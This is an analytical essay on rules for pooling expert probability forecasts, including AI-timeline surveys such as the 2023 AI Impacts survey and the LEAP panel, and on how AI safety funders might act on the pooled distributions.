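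Cooke also reports the error of each rule's median as a multiple of the true value. The average error was 3.8 for the linear pool and 1,472 for quantile averaging, but a few enormous errors explain most of that gap. The geometric mean error, which they affect much less, was 0.43 for the linear pool and 0.63 for quantile averaging.

### Covid deaths, electricity and financial losses

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked teams to forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead for the United States as a whole, each state and Washington, D.C. The teams gave each forecast as 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. Taylor and Meng combined the forecasts made between June 2020 and January 2022 and scored 74 weeks of them. Yu and colleagues used the same data but scored only the last 42 weeks.

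Both teams scored forecasts by the average penalty across the 23 quantiles. At the 99% quantile, the penalty is 99 times as large when the outcome is 100 deaths above the forecast as when it is 100 deaths below. At the median, the two penalties are equal.

Taylor and Meng also forecast hourly electricity prices on the Nord Pool market a day ahead, using several statistical models, and scored four years of forecasts. The table shows how much better or worse each rule did than the linear pool. In the electricity row, each rule combines three of the models.

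| Forecasts | Quantile averaging | Angular averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Covid deaths, national (Taylor and Meng) | 5.5% better | 4.8% better |
| Covid deaths, typical location (Taylor and Meng) | 5.0% worse | 0.8% better |
| Covid deaths, national (Yu and colleagues) | 12.5% better | 9.3% better |
| Covid deaths, typical location (Yu and colleagues) | 4.5% worse | 2.2% better |
| Electricity prices | 1.4% worse | 0.6% better |

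Quantile averaging did best for the country as a whole and worst for the states with the most deaths. Outlying forecasts seem to explain much of its deficit. When Taylor and Meng dropped the forecasts with the highest and lowest means, quantile averaging's deficit for the typical location shrank from 5.0% to 1.2%. The linear pool also improved, by 2.8%, the best result of any method they tried on that measure.

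The ranking can also depend on how one averages across locations. In Yu and colleagues' data, quantile averaging has a lower average penalty than the linear pool, 43.7 deaths against 44.1, because the national figures are so large. The linear pool does better if every location counts equally in percentage terms.

In both analyses, quantile averaging was better at the highest quantiles, while the linear pool did well in the middle. Yu and colleagues found that the linear pool's 95% ranges averaged 706 deaths wide, compared with 377 for quantile averaging, and that the linear pool was worse calibrated at most probability levels. The linear pool's upper tail was therefore too long for deaths a few weeks ahead. Their radial method, which can switch between the two rules at different points on the curve, beat the linear pool by 4.0% for the typical location.

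In financial risk, by contrast, averaging probabilities was among the strongest approaches in one study. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) combined 90 methods for forecasting the loss that an investment should exceed on only a small share of days, and the average loss on those days. Averaging probabilities produced more extreme forecasts than simply averaging the methods' loss figures, and the more extreme forecasts did well.

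Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy often mattered as much as the choice of rule. For electricity prices, weighting improved the linear pool by 3.9% and made quantile averaging equally accurate.

### Yes/no events

Averaging log-odds has its best results on yes/no questions answered by large groups of people. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Their rule averages the log-odds and then extremises the result by a factor fitted to past data. Both this rule and the average of log-odds without extremising beat the plain average and the median.

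A comparison on 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, found the same order for the simple rules. The typical question had 78 forecasters. The table uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better for both scores, and always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

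| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Log score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts count more | Log score, recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremised by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Plain average | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy more than changing the rule did. Extremising made almost no difference to the Brier score but worsened the log score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The comparison covered only probabilities between 1% and 99%, so we can't tell from it which rule is best when one expert says 10% and another says one in a million.

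*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) also found that the median of the first 30 forecasts on each question in a forecasting tournament was generally more accurate than their plain average.

### Language models as forecasters

Researchers can now pool forecasts from language models as they do forecasts from people. The choice of pooling rule makes little difference when the forecasts come from one system. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports Brier scores of 0.1140 for the average of ten forecasts, 0.1142 for the average without the highest and lowest, and 0.1138 for the median.

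The rule mattered more when Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, pooled 15 different models. Douven used 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, so that no model had seen the answers in training. For the ten larger models, which run on their makers' servers, the plain average had a Brier score of 0.312, the median 0.343 and the geometric mean of odds 0.360.

All three scores are worse than the 0.25 that always saying 50% would earn. The models had little information about these questions, which they answered without web search, and their forecasts were too confident. The plain average probably scored best because it usually stays closest to 50%. A weighting that Douven fitted to earlier questions scored 0.241, barely better than always saying 50%. It gave the largest weights to models whose errors differed from the others', and a model's own accuracy had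 little effect on its weight.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used a much larger set of questions, from the ForecastBench benchmark, to test how often a pair of models could match or beat a stronger model. Of 1,121 pairs, 6.2% did so with the plain average and 4.6% with the geometric mean of odds. When they fitted the weights on a random half of the questions and scored the pairs on the other half, the figures rose to 28.1% for averaging probabilities and 7.5% for averaging log-odds. The fitted weights didn't have to sum to 1, so they could also correct models whose probabilities were generally too high or too low.

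Tammet and colleagues point out that studies of language models usually don't account for how much the forecasts depend on one another. Without measuring that dependence, we can't tell how much of the plain average's advantage comes from overconfidence and how much from models repeating the same evidence.

### Why the results conflict

Which rule forecasts more accurately depends mostly on whether the experts' own ranges are too narrow. Suppose a large panel forecasts the year of an event. Each expert gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, and the centres of those curves also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years. The quantile average then has a standard deviation of 10 years, and the linear pool has one of 14.1 years. The table gives the average penalty under the continuous ranked probability score, in years.

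| Typical miss of the panel's average date (standard deviation) | Quantile averaging | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, as the experts' own ranges imply | 5.64 | 5.84 |
| 14.1 years, because the experts are overconfident | 8.18 | 7.98 |

Cooke's experts were like those in the second row. The teams forecasting national Covid deaths were closer to those in the first row, since the linear pool's ranges were too wide.

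On yes/no questions, averaging log-odds usually gives a more extreme forecast than the plain average. It was more accurate on the geopolitical and Metaculus questions, probably because the people in a crowd know different things. It was less accurate with Douven's language models, whose forecasts were already too extreme.

The amount of disagreement also differs between samples. If the centres in the example were scattered by only 2 years, the linear pool's standard deviation would be 10.2 years and the two rules would score almost the same. In David Seaver's 1978 experiment, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, and the plain average and the geometric mean of odds performed about equally well. The answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules rarely differ by much.

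### What the tests can't show about a 1% tail

The usual scores barely depend on the far tail. In the example with the large panel, the better rule scores only 2% to 4% better, yet the chance that the event comes more than 30 years after the average date is 0.13% under quantile averaging and 1.7% under the linear pool, about 13 times as high. Many of the gaps in the survey and Covid tests are about as small, so rules with nearly equal scores there can have very different tails.

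A direct test would count how often outcomes land in the tail. Suppose a pooling rule gives a 1% chance to outcomes beyond some point, and we want to know whether the true chance is 1% or 3%. In 260 independent forecasts, we'd expect about 3 outcomes beyond that point if the rule is right and about 8 if the true chance is 3%. If we call the tail too thin when 6 or more outcomes land there, we will wrongly reject a correct tail about 5% of the time and detect the 3% tail about 80% of the time. With far fewer forecasts, we can't keep false rejections that rare and still detect the 3% tail that often.

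Few of the tests come close to this for the 1% tail. The US inflation survey has 56 yearly outcomes. Cooke's studies have 580 test questions in total, but the experts' outermost quantiles were usually 5% and 95%. The Covid data have thousands of outcomes, but deaths in different states and successive weeks rose and fell together, so they are equivalent to far fewer independent outcomes. Daily electricity prices and investment losses provide enough outcomes, but only for forecasts a day or so ahead. All the tests on quantities use forecasts made at most a year ahead.

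A one-time event has only one outcome. The table shows the probability of a long wait under each rule for the three waiting-time experts.

| Years without the event | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 51% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 20% | 26% | 0.02% |
| 300 | 7.4% | 1.8% | less than 1 in 100 billion |

A quiet century would be strong evidence against the geometric pool, because the linear pool gives it about 1,000 times the probability that the geometric pool does. But it would do little to distinguish the linear pool from quantile averaging. Even 300 quiet years would favour the linear pool, which has a longer tail, over quantile averaging by only about 4 to 1.

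## What pooling does to forecasts of advanced AI

Pooling accounts for much of the late tail in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Adamczewski reanalysed under a different pooling rule. The respondents answered in October 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so their forecasts are out of date, but they are still the clearest example of how each rule combines several hundred real and very different forecasts.

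### One survey, two rules

The table gives the years by which the combined forecast reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. "Tasks" and "occupations" are the survey's two near-identical questions about when machines could do all human work better and more cheaply. (The original paper put the 50% date for occupations at 2116, slightly later than this recalculation.)

| Question | Pooling rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
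|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged | Median pool | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Only part of the drop from 2843 to 2103 comes from the median pool. The bottom row also merges the two questions, which has a large effect because the task question drew much earlier dates. Its curves now pass through all three of each person's answers, but that change has little effect.

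The published dates allow a fairer comparison. Adamczewski weighted the two questions equally, so a linear pool of the merged answers is the average of the two linear pools in the table. In 2048, the task curve is at about 50% and the occupation curve is at just under 20%, which average about 35%. In 2103, they are at just under 80% and just under 50%, which average just under 65%.

| Chance of full automation, both questions merged | Median pool | Linear pool |
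|---|---|---|
| By 2048 | 20% | about 35% |
| Between 2048 and 2103 | 60% | about 30% |
| After 2103 | 20% | about 35% |

With the question held fixed, the linear pool is wider at both ends. It puts at least 10% of its probability after 2843, which is half of the 20% that the occupation curve puts there.

Adamczewski also compared the two rules on six questions, applying both to the same fitted curves each time. The six are the two general questions and questions about four single occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). In all six, the median pool gives a lower probability than the other rule in early years and a higher one in later years.

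The gap between the linear and median pools is widest for the automation of all occupations. By 2500, most respondents' curves are close to 100%, so the median pool is too. The linear pool doesn't reach 80% until 2843. If 60% of respondents were certain of automation by 2500, the other 40% would have to give it less than a 50% chance on average to keep the linear pool below 80%. Nearly all of the linear pool's tail beyond 2500 therefore comes from a minority of respondents, whose view the median pool leaves out.

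### Two camps

Respondents' probabilities that all occupations will be automatable form two clusters for 2080 and 2100, one near zero and one near 100%. The linear pool reaches 50% in 2110 because the two clusters roughly balance around then, though probably few respondents put the chance near 50%. The question about tasks divided respondents less sharply.

The median pool hides the split differently. When the two camps are similar in size, a few people in the middle determine the median, so it can climb quickly as their curves rise. Its 55-year range, from 2048 to 2103, therefore doesn't show that respondents agree. The middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether one pools probabilities or years, and has very low confidence that it improves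 on the linear pool.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how the survey framed its questions. Half the respondents to the task question gave answers in years, and their median for a 50% chance was 20 years. The other half gave probabilities, and their median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. Nothing suggests that the two halves held different beliefs, yet pooling their answers treats the gap as a difference of opinion. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might say expert opinion on this question is unstable, rather than that the experts disagree.

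### Why the other rules broke down

Quantile averaging gives unusable results on these data. The mean answer for when there would be a 90% chance that all occupations are automatable was about a million years, while the median was 100 years. For a 10% chance, the mean was about 508,000 years and the median was 40. An averaged curve would therefore put about 90% of the probability more than 500,000 years away. Adamczewski considered taking the geometric mean of the years instead, but found numerical and conceptual problems with that too.

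The geometric mean of odds was no better. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly that, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%. A single 0% or 100% forces the pooled forecast to the same value, and the formula is undefined if both are present.

Adamczewski got the rule to work by replacing probabilities beyond chosen limits with the limits themselves. With limits of 10% and 90%, the result roughly matches the linear pool. Adamczewski considers limits that tight extreme, since the survey asked people for the dates at which they would give 10% and 90%. Accepting the linear pool's late tail here in effect means treating a respondent who is 99.9% sure of automation by some date as only 90% sure. That may be sensible if most such answers are overconfident, but it is a strong assumption about several hundred researchers.

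### Where the fitted curves mislead

Some of the tail comes from the fitted curves rather than from anyone's answers. The original team fitted each gamma curve by minimising the squared gap between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. This measure counts a gap of a given size equally at 50% and at 99%, although near 99% it represents a far larger change in belief. When a curve couldn't match all three answers, it tended to match two and miss the third, which was always the answer for 10% or 90%.

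Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. In one, the odds at the respondent's 10% point were wrong by a factor of 13. For the respondent whose 90% became 99.98%, the odds were wrong by a factor of 777. Penalising the gaps with logarithms removes the worst of these errors but hardly changes the combined curve, because most of the fits were acceptable.

Among people asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years, at least 15% saw no chance that all occupations would be automatable even within 50 years. Their three zeros fit a wait of 60 years as well as one of 6,000, so no fitting method can recover a date from them, and the result depends on the analyst's choice of method. These people are about 7% of everyone who answered the question. If their fitted curves all lie beyond 2843, they account for more than a third of the 20% probability of a date after 2843 in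 the linear pool.

### How a current panel pools its forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys several hundred specialists about once a month, uses a similar method. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, using a beta curve for quantities with both a floor and a ceiling, such as percentages, and a gamma curve for quantities with only one limit. They then combine the curves in a weighted linear pool. They warn that the pooled distribution is less reliable beyond the experts' 25% and 75% quantiles. Linear pooling also isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, they note, citing Ranjan and Gneiting's proof that an average of calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated.

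One LEAP question concerns the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The middle half of a typical expert's forecast runs from 9% to 28%, a span of 19 points. The middle half of the pooled forecast runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, a span of 27 points, and is wider because the experts disagree with one another.

Disagreement among the experts accounts for 47% of the pooled variance on that question, up from 35% in the forecasts for 2025. For the share of drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, it accounts for 59% in the 2027 and 2030 forecasts. The average over all such questions is 51%, which implies that the pool's standard deviation is about 1.4 times what the experts' individual uncertainty alone would produce.

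That is a moderate widening, and most of these quantities can't have a long tail. A share of work hours can't exceed 100%, so a beta curve fitted to it stops there. Long tails become a problem for quantities with no upper limit, such as dates.

### Dates for AGI, cut off at 2100

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, who have very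 good records in forecasting tournaments.

These figures are the medians of the experts' answers at each percentile, which is what the panel usually reports. They reflect a typical expert's own uncertainty, and disagreement between the experts doesn't widen the range. A linear pool of the same answers would probably have a longer tail.

The condition "before 2100" removes the rest of the tail. To undo it, multiply each probability by the 80% chance that AGI arrives in time. (Multiplying one median by another is only an approximation.)

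| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% at about 2057, not 2050. The remaining 20% has no date and covers every year after 2100 as well as never. The 2023 survey's task question also left about 20% for the years after 2110, but its fitted curves spread that probability over the following centuries. LEAP's approach reflects what the experts said more faithfully, but it means nobody can calculate a 90% date from the published figures.

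A cut-off at 2100 greatly shortens the pooled forecast of the three waiting-time experts. Their linear pool gives the event a 76% chance of happening in the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, close to the LEAP figure. Conditional on that, the pool's median falls from 13.8 years to 7.7, and its 90% quantile falls from 241 years to 41. The 200-year expert puts only 31% of their probability inside that period, so their share of the conditional forecast drops from a third to about 14%.

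Another complication is that the question asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. Similar wording had already caused confusion when the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would pick each of three scenarios of AI progress in 2030, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. The Institute revised its report after readers objected in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

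### Disagreement grows with the horizon

The balance between each forecaster's own doubt and the disagreement among forecasters depends on the question and the time horizon. Karger and colleagues measured it for forecasts of the US economy. They asked each person for an overall forecast and for one that assumed rapid AI progress by 2030. They could then split the pooled variance by scenario (rapid or slower progress) as well as by forecaster, using the law of total variance at each step.

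The table gives the results for GDP growth and labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one). "All experts" combines economists with specialists from AI companies and policy institutes.

| Forecast | Group | Each expert's doubt within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Which scenario occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | All experts | 79% | 16% | 5% |
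| GDP growth, 2050 | All experts | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Labour participation, 2030 | AI experts | 83% | 16% | 2% |
| Labour participation, 2050 | AI experts | 34% | 62% | 4% |
| Labour participation, 2050 | Superforecasters | 72% | 25% | 3% |

For GDP growth in 2030, the choice of pooling rule makes little difference to the spread. Disagreement among the experts makes the linear pool's standard deviation about 9% larger than it would be from their individual uncertainty alone. For the AI experts' forecasts of labour participation in 2050, disagreement makes the standard deviation 63% larger.

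The AI experts' pooled forecast of labour participation in 2050 is wider than the superforecasters' because the AI experts disagree more with one another. Within a scenario, an individual's uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points in both groups. Disagreement adds a further 5.4 points among the AI experts and 2.5 points among the superforecasters.

The values in the last column are small because most experts don't expect rapid AI progress to change the economy very much by 2030. Karger and colleagues show the opposite case with two invented forecasters. One expects 8% growth under rapid progress and gives that scenario a 40% chance, while the other expects 6% and gives it a 10% chance. Both expect growth of 2% or slightly more otherwise. In this example, the choice of scenario accounts for 89% of the variance. But the typical real expert predicted growth of 3.5% for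 2030 under rapid progress and 2.5% overall, so knowing the scenario would reduce their uncertainty only a little.

The 62% is rough, because only about 50 AI experts took part and the calculation leaves out about a quarter of their answers on that item. Karger and colleagues also fitted bell curves to the answers. Bell curves have thin tails, so the shares describe ordinary spread and don't measure how likely an extreme outcome is.

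### How the slow forecasts have done

A linear pool gives a fixed weight to forecasters who expect advanced AI to arrive late, so it matters whether their other forecasts have been accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

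Mathematics produced the largest misses. In mid-2025, the median LEAP expert thought AI would solve 75% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, by the end of 2030. A quarter of the experts expected 60% or less. By September 2026, AI had reached 94%. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030, so at least three-quarters were too slow by more than four years. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026.

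The pattern extends beyond mathematics:

- **Coding.** The median expert forecast a score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming tasks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd reports that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.
- **Length of tasks.** In spring 2026, the median expert thought that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.
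- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

Todd also predicted progress that was too slow on several of these, and blames a kind of averaging. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or fall back to the older one. Todd's forecasts often landed halfway between the two, but AI stayed on the faster trend. Quantile averaging failed in the same way on Howerton and colleagues' epidemic models, when it put the combined forecast's second hump between two real possibilities.

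Bayes' rule shows how much such misses should reduce an expert's weight. In 2025, the middle half of LEAP experts gave AI a 10% to 50% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. If AI has now solved one, an expert who said 50% should have five times the weight of one who said 10%, assuming they started with equal weights. If the 5-year expert had said 50%, the 20-year expert 20% and the 200-year expert 10%, equal starting weights would become 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%.

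| Linear pool of the three experts | Equal weights | Weights after the mathematics result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of waiting more than 100 years | 20% | 8% |
| 90% quantile | 241 years | 65 years |
| 99% quantile | 701 years | 505 years |

The 90% quantile falls by almost three-quarters but the 99% quantile by just over a quarter, because an expert who expects slow progress and keeps an eighth of the weight still accounts for the entire far tail.

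The calculation assumes that people who were wrong about mathematics are likely to be wrong about dates in the same direction. This has some support, since people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* But people can expect advanced AI to arrive late without expecting slow benchmark gains. Epoch AI's example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that advanced AI is several decades away. Someone may expect rapid progress on benchmarks but think that they measure little of what matters. If that person forecast FrontierMath poorly, the error would be weak evidence about their date.

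Other late forecasters expect bottlenecks. One LEAP expert wrote that speeding up most of the economy would raise the cost of the parts that AI can't yet do, as extra shipping would raise the cost of a blocked canal. The record so far doesn't contradict this view. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Bottlenecks are a good reason to expect slow changes in growth or employment, but a weaker reason to give a late date in the 2023 survey, whose instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption.

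All of the scored forecasts looked ahead a few years at most, and many concerned benchmarks. They are good evidence against the belief that AI capabilities would improve slowly in 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence about a 5% or 10% chance that some obstacle will delay full automation until the next century. AI could improve quickly at first and still meet such an obstacle later.

Experts disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Half a year earlier, the median LEAP expert gave a one-in-five chance that AGI would not arrive before 2100. Superintelligence is normally a more demanding standard than AGI, so the gap between the two views is larger than the dates suggest. The LEAP experts answered before the mathematics results of September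 2026 and may have changed their forecasts since.

Earlier changes in LEAP's forecasts were small. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its members to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point.

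## The case for acting on the pooled distribution

A funder of AI safety work has to make grants now, while experts still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. The funder can pool their forecasts into a single distribution and choose the grants with the highest expected value. The expected value of a grant is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability.

People who favour this approach point out that every choice implies a probability anyway. A funder who rejects a ten-year research programme because AI will arrive first has in effect judged this likely enough that the programme isn't worth funding. Stating the probability at least lets others check it.

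Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues for acting on best estimates rather than holding a range of probabilities and acting only when an action looks good across the whole range. Greenblatt objects that a range covering every plausible belief usually runs from almost 0 to almost 1, so people who followed the second policy would be unable to act. Greenblatt grants that no argument forces anyone to maximise expected value and, when judging risky actions, allows for the chance that one's model is wrong.

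### Averaging the experts' valuations

Suppose an action has payoff u(x) if the event happens in year x. Expert i, whose weight is wᵢ, gives that year probability pᵢ(x). Adding up over all years, the expected value under the linear pool is

Σ [w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + w₃p₃(x)] × u(x)

= w₁ Σ p₁(x)u(x) + w₂ Σ p₂(x)u(x) + w₃ Σ p₃(x)u(x)

The second line is the weighted average of the experts' own expected values. A funder who uses the linear pool can therefore ask each expert for a grant's expected value and take the weighted average of the answers, without constructing the pooled distribution.

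Take a project that needs five years and is worth 100 if it finishes before the event and nothing otherwise.

| Forecast | Expected value of the project |
|---|---|
| 5-year expert | 37 |
| 20-year expert | 78 |
| 200-year expert | 98 |
| Linear pool | 71 |
| Quantile averaging | 94 |
| Geometric pool | 65 |
| Median pool | 78 |

Only the linear pool gives the average of the first three rows. Quantile averaging would give the same result if the payoff rose linearly with the length of the wait, because both rules produce distributions with the same mean.

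The other rules can also recommend a bet that every expert rejects. The two experts in the earlier example have bell curves centred on 2035 and 2065, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the event falls between 2045 and 2055. Each expert gives that a 13.6% chance, so neither would pay $25 for the ticket. The quantile average and the geometric pool both produce a bell curve centred on 2050, which gives the same ten years a 38% chance. A funder who relied on either rule would pay $25, almost twice what either expert thinks the ticket is worth.

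The same thing can happen whenever the pooled distribution isn't a weighted average of the experts' distributions. Each distribution is a point in a space with one dimension for each possible outcome. The weighted averages fill the region between the experts' points, and a flat surface can always separate that region from a pooled distribution outside it. The tilt of the surface gives the payoffs of a bet that looks good under the pooled distribution and bad to every expert.

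But a bet that every expert would reject can still be worth taking. In the earlier example, two experts each say 25% when their combined evidence supports 10%. Both would refuse to accept $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, because they think it is worth $25. Someone who knew what both of them knew would value it at $10 and sell. So the argument from expected value, like the one from total probability, applies only to experts who hold rival models of the same evidence. It also takes the weights as given.

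### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that people should plan around a wide distribution of dates for transformative AI and stop trying to decide whether "short" or "long" timelines are right. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

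The argument starts from the fact that well-informed peers have debated the date for years without converging. To hold a narrow range of years, you would have to think it very unlikely that some of them see the matter more clearly than you do, but Ord thinks this happens about half the time. The peers also come from different fields, so nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

Many of the experts have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is well known for expecting advanced AI soon. His forecast for AI that matches the best humans at nearly all mental work peaked in 2028, but with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and there was a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. Ord also shows three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. He remarks that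 a mixture of the three, which is a linear pool, would be a respectable forecast.

Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from 3 years to 100 years.

Reducing such a distribution to one date would lead to bad plans. Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance that the event would come in the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later ones. Someone who planned only for the likeliest term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord also warns officials against using the uncertainty to pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who is told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because the uncertainty probably won't clear until AI is close, and by then only crude responses will be left.

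Two opposing pieces of advice follow. The first is to hedge against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, by preparing for it somewhat more than its probability alone would justify. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much.

The second is to take on more work that has its effect slowly, such as founding a research field, writing a book or training students. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book loses about a fifth of its value. A loss of that size rarely changes a decision, because someone's best option is often several times better than the next one. But AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours work that has an immediate effect. Allowing for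 both, Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

The 80% figure depends only on the first five years of the distribution. If Ord moved the 90% point from 100 years to 1,000, the book would be worth the same. Evidence about the next few years matters far more, and a good deal has appeared since Ord wrote in March 2026.

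In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. Kokotajlo, a co-author and previously the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. Others are unmoved. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of revised forecasts, has a section on the many sceptics. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord still expected transformative AI to be about a decade away.

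The lasting disagreement supports a broad distribution, but the weights within it can change. After the mathematics result, the three waiting-time experts' weights shifted to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%, which lowered the five-year project's expected value from 71 to 55.

### Early dates and leverage

Greenblatt agreed with Ord's main claim in the forum discussion of the essay, but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. One reason is that his forecast differs from Ord's. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, though this is an earlier milestone than Ord's. On those figures, a five-year project that has to finish before AI research is automated loses about half its expected value.

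Greenblatt's other reasons concern leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a particular time. Early arrival is more neglected and probably more dangerous. It is also easier to plan for, because less of the world will have changed. And work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than the reverse.

Leverage is part of the payoff, so none of this requires a different way of pooling. The linear pool of the three experts' forecasts gives a 29% chance that the event comes within five years. If a grant dollar does twice as much good in that case, early arrival should get 45% of the weight in the decision, which makes Ord's advice to hedge precise.

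If the experts also disagree about leverage, we have to multiply each expert's probability by that expert's own payoff before averaging. Suppose one expert gives early arrival an 80% chance and thinks a grant would do 3 units of good in that case, while another gives it a 20% chance and thinks the grant would do 1 unit. Their valuations are 2.4 and 0.2, which average 1.3. Averaging the probabilities and the payoffs separately gives a 50% chance of 2 units, or 1.0. The difference matters for AI because some people, like Greenblatt, both expect early arrival and think effort counts for more if it happens.

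Whether early dates offer more leverage depends partly on who is deciding. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It measures the value of preventing an AI takeover as the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The note estimates that the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable with a 2035 date than with a 2027 date, mainly because a rapid transition in 2027 would be more likely to leave power in a few hands. It also estimates that the future would be 55% to 90% more valuable with a 2035 date than with a 2045 date, because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045.

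Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on the 2027 case only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks many experienced researchers and policymakers could. Funders probably couldn't, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, with no time to train people or build organisations. The note therefore favours the middle date for funders, and dates more than ten years away for work on making the future better if humans stay in control.

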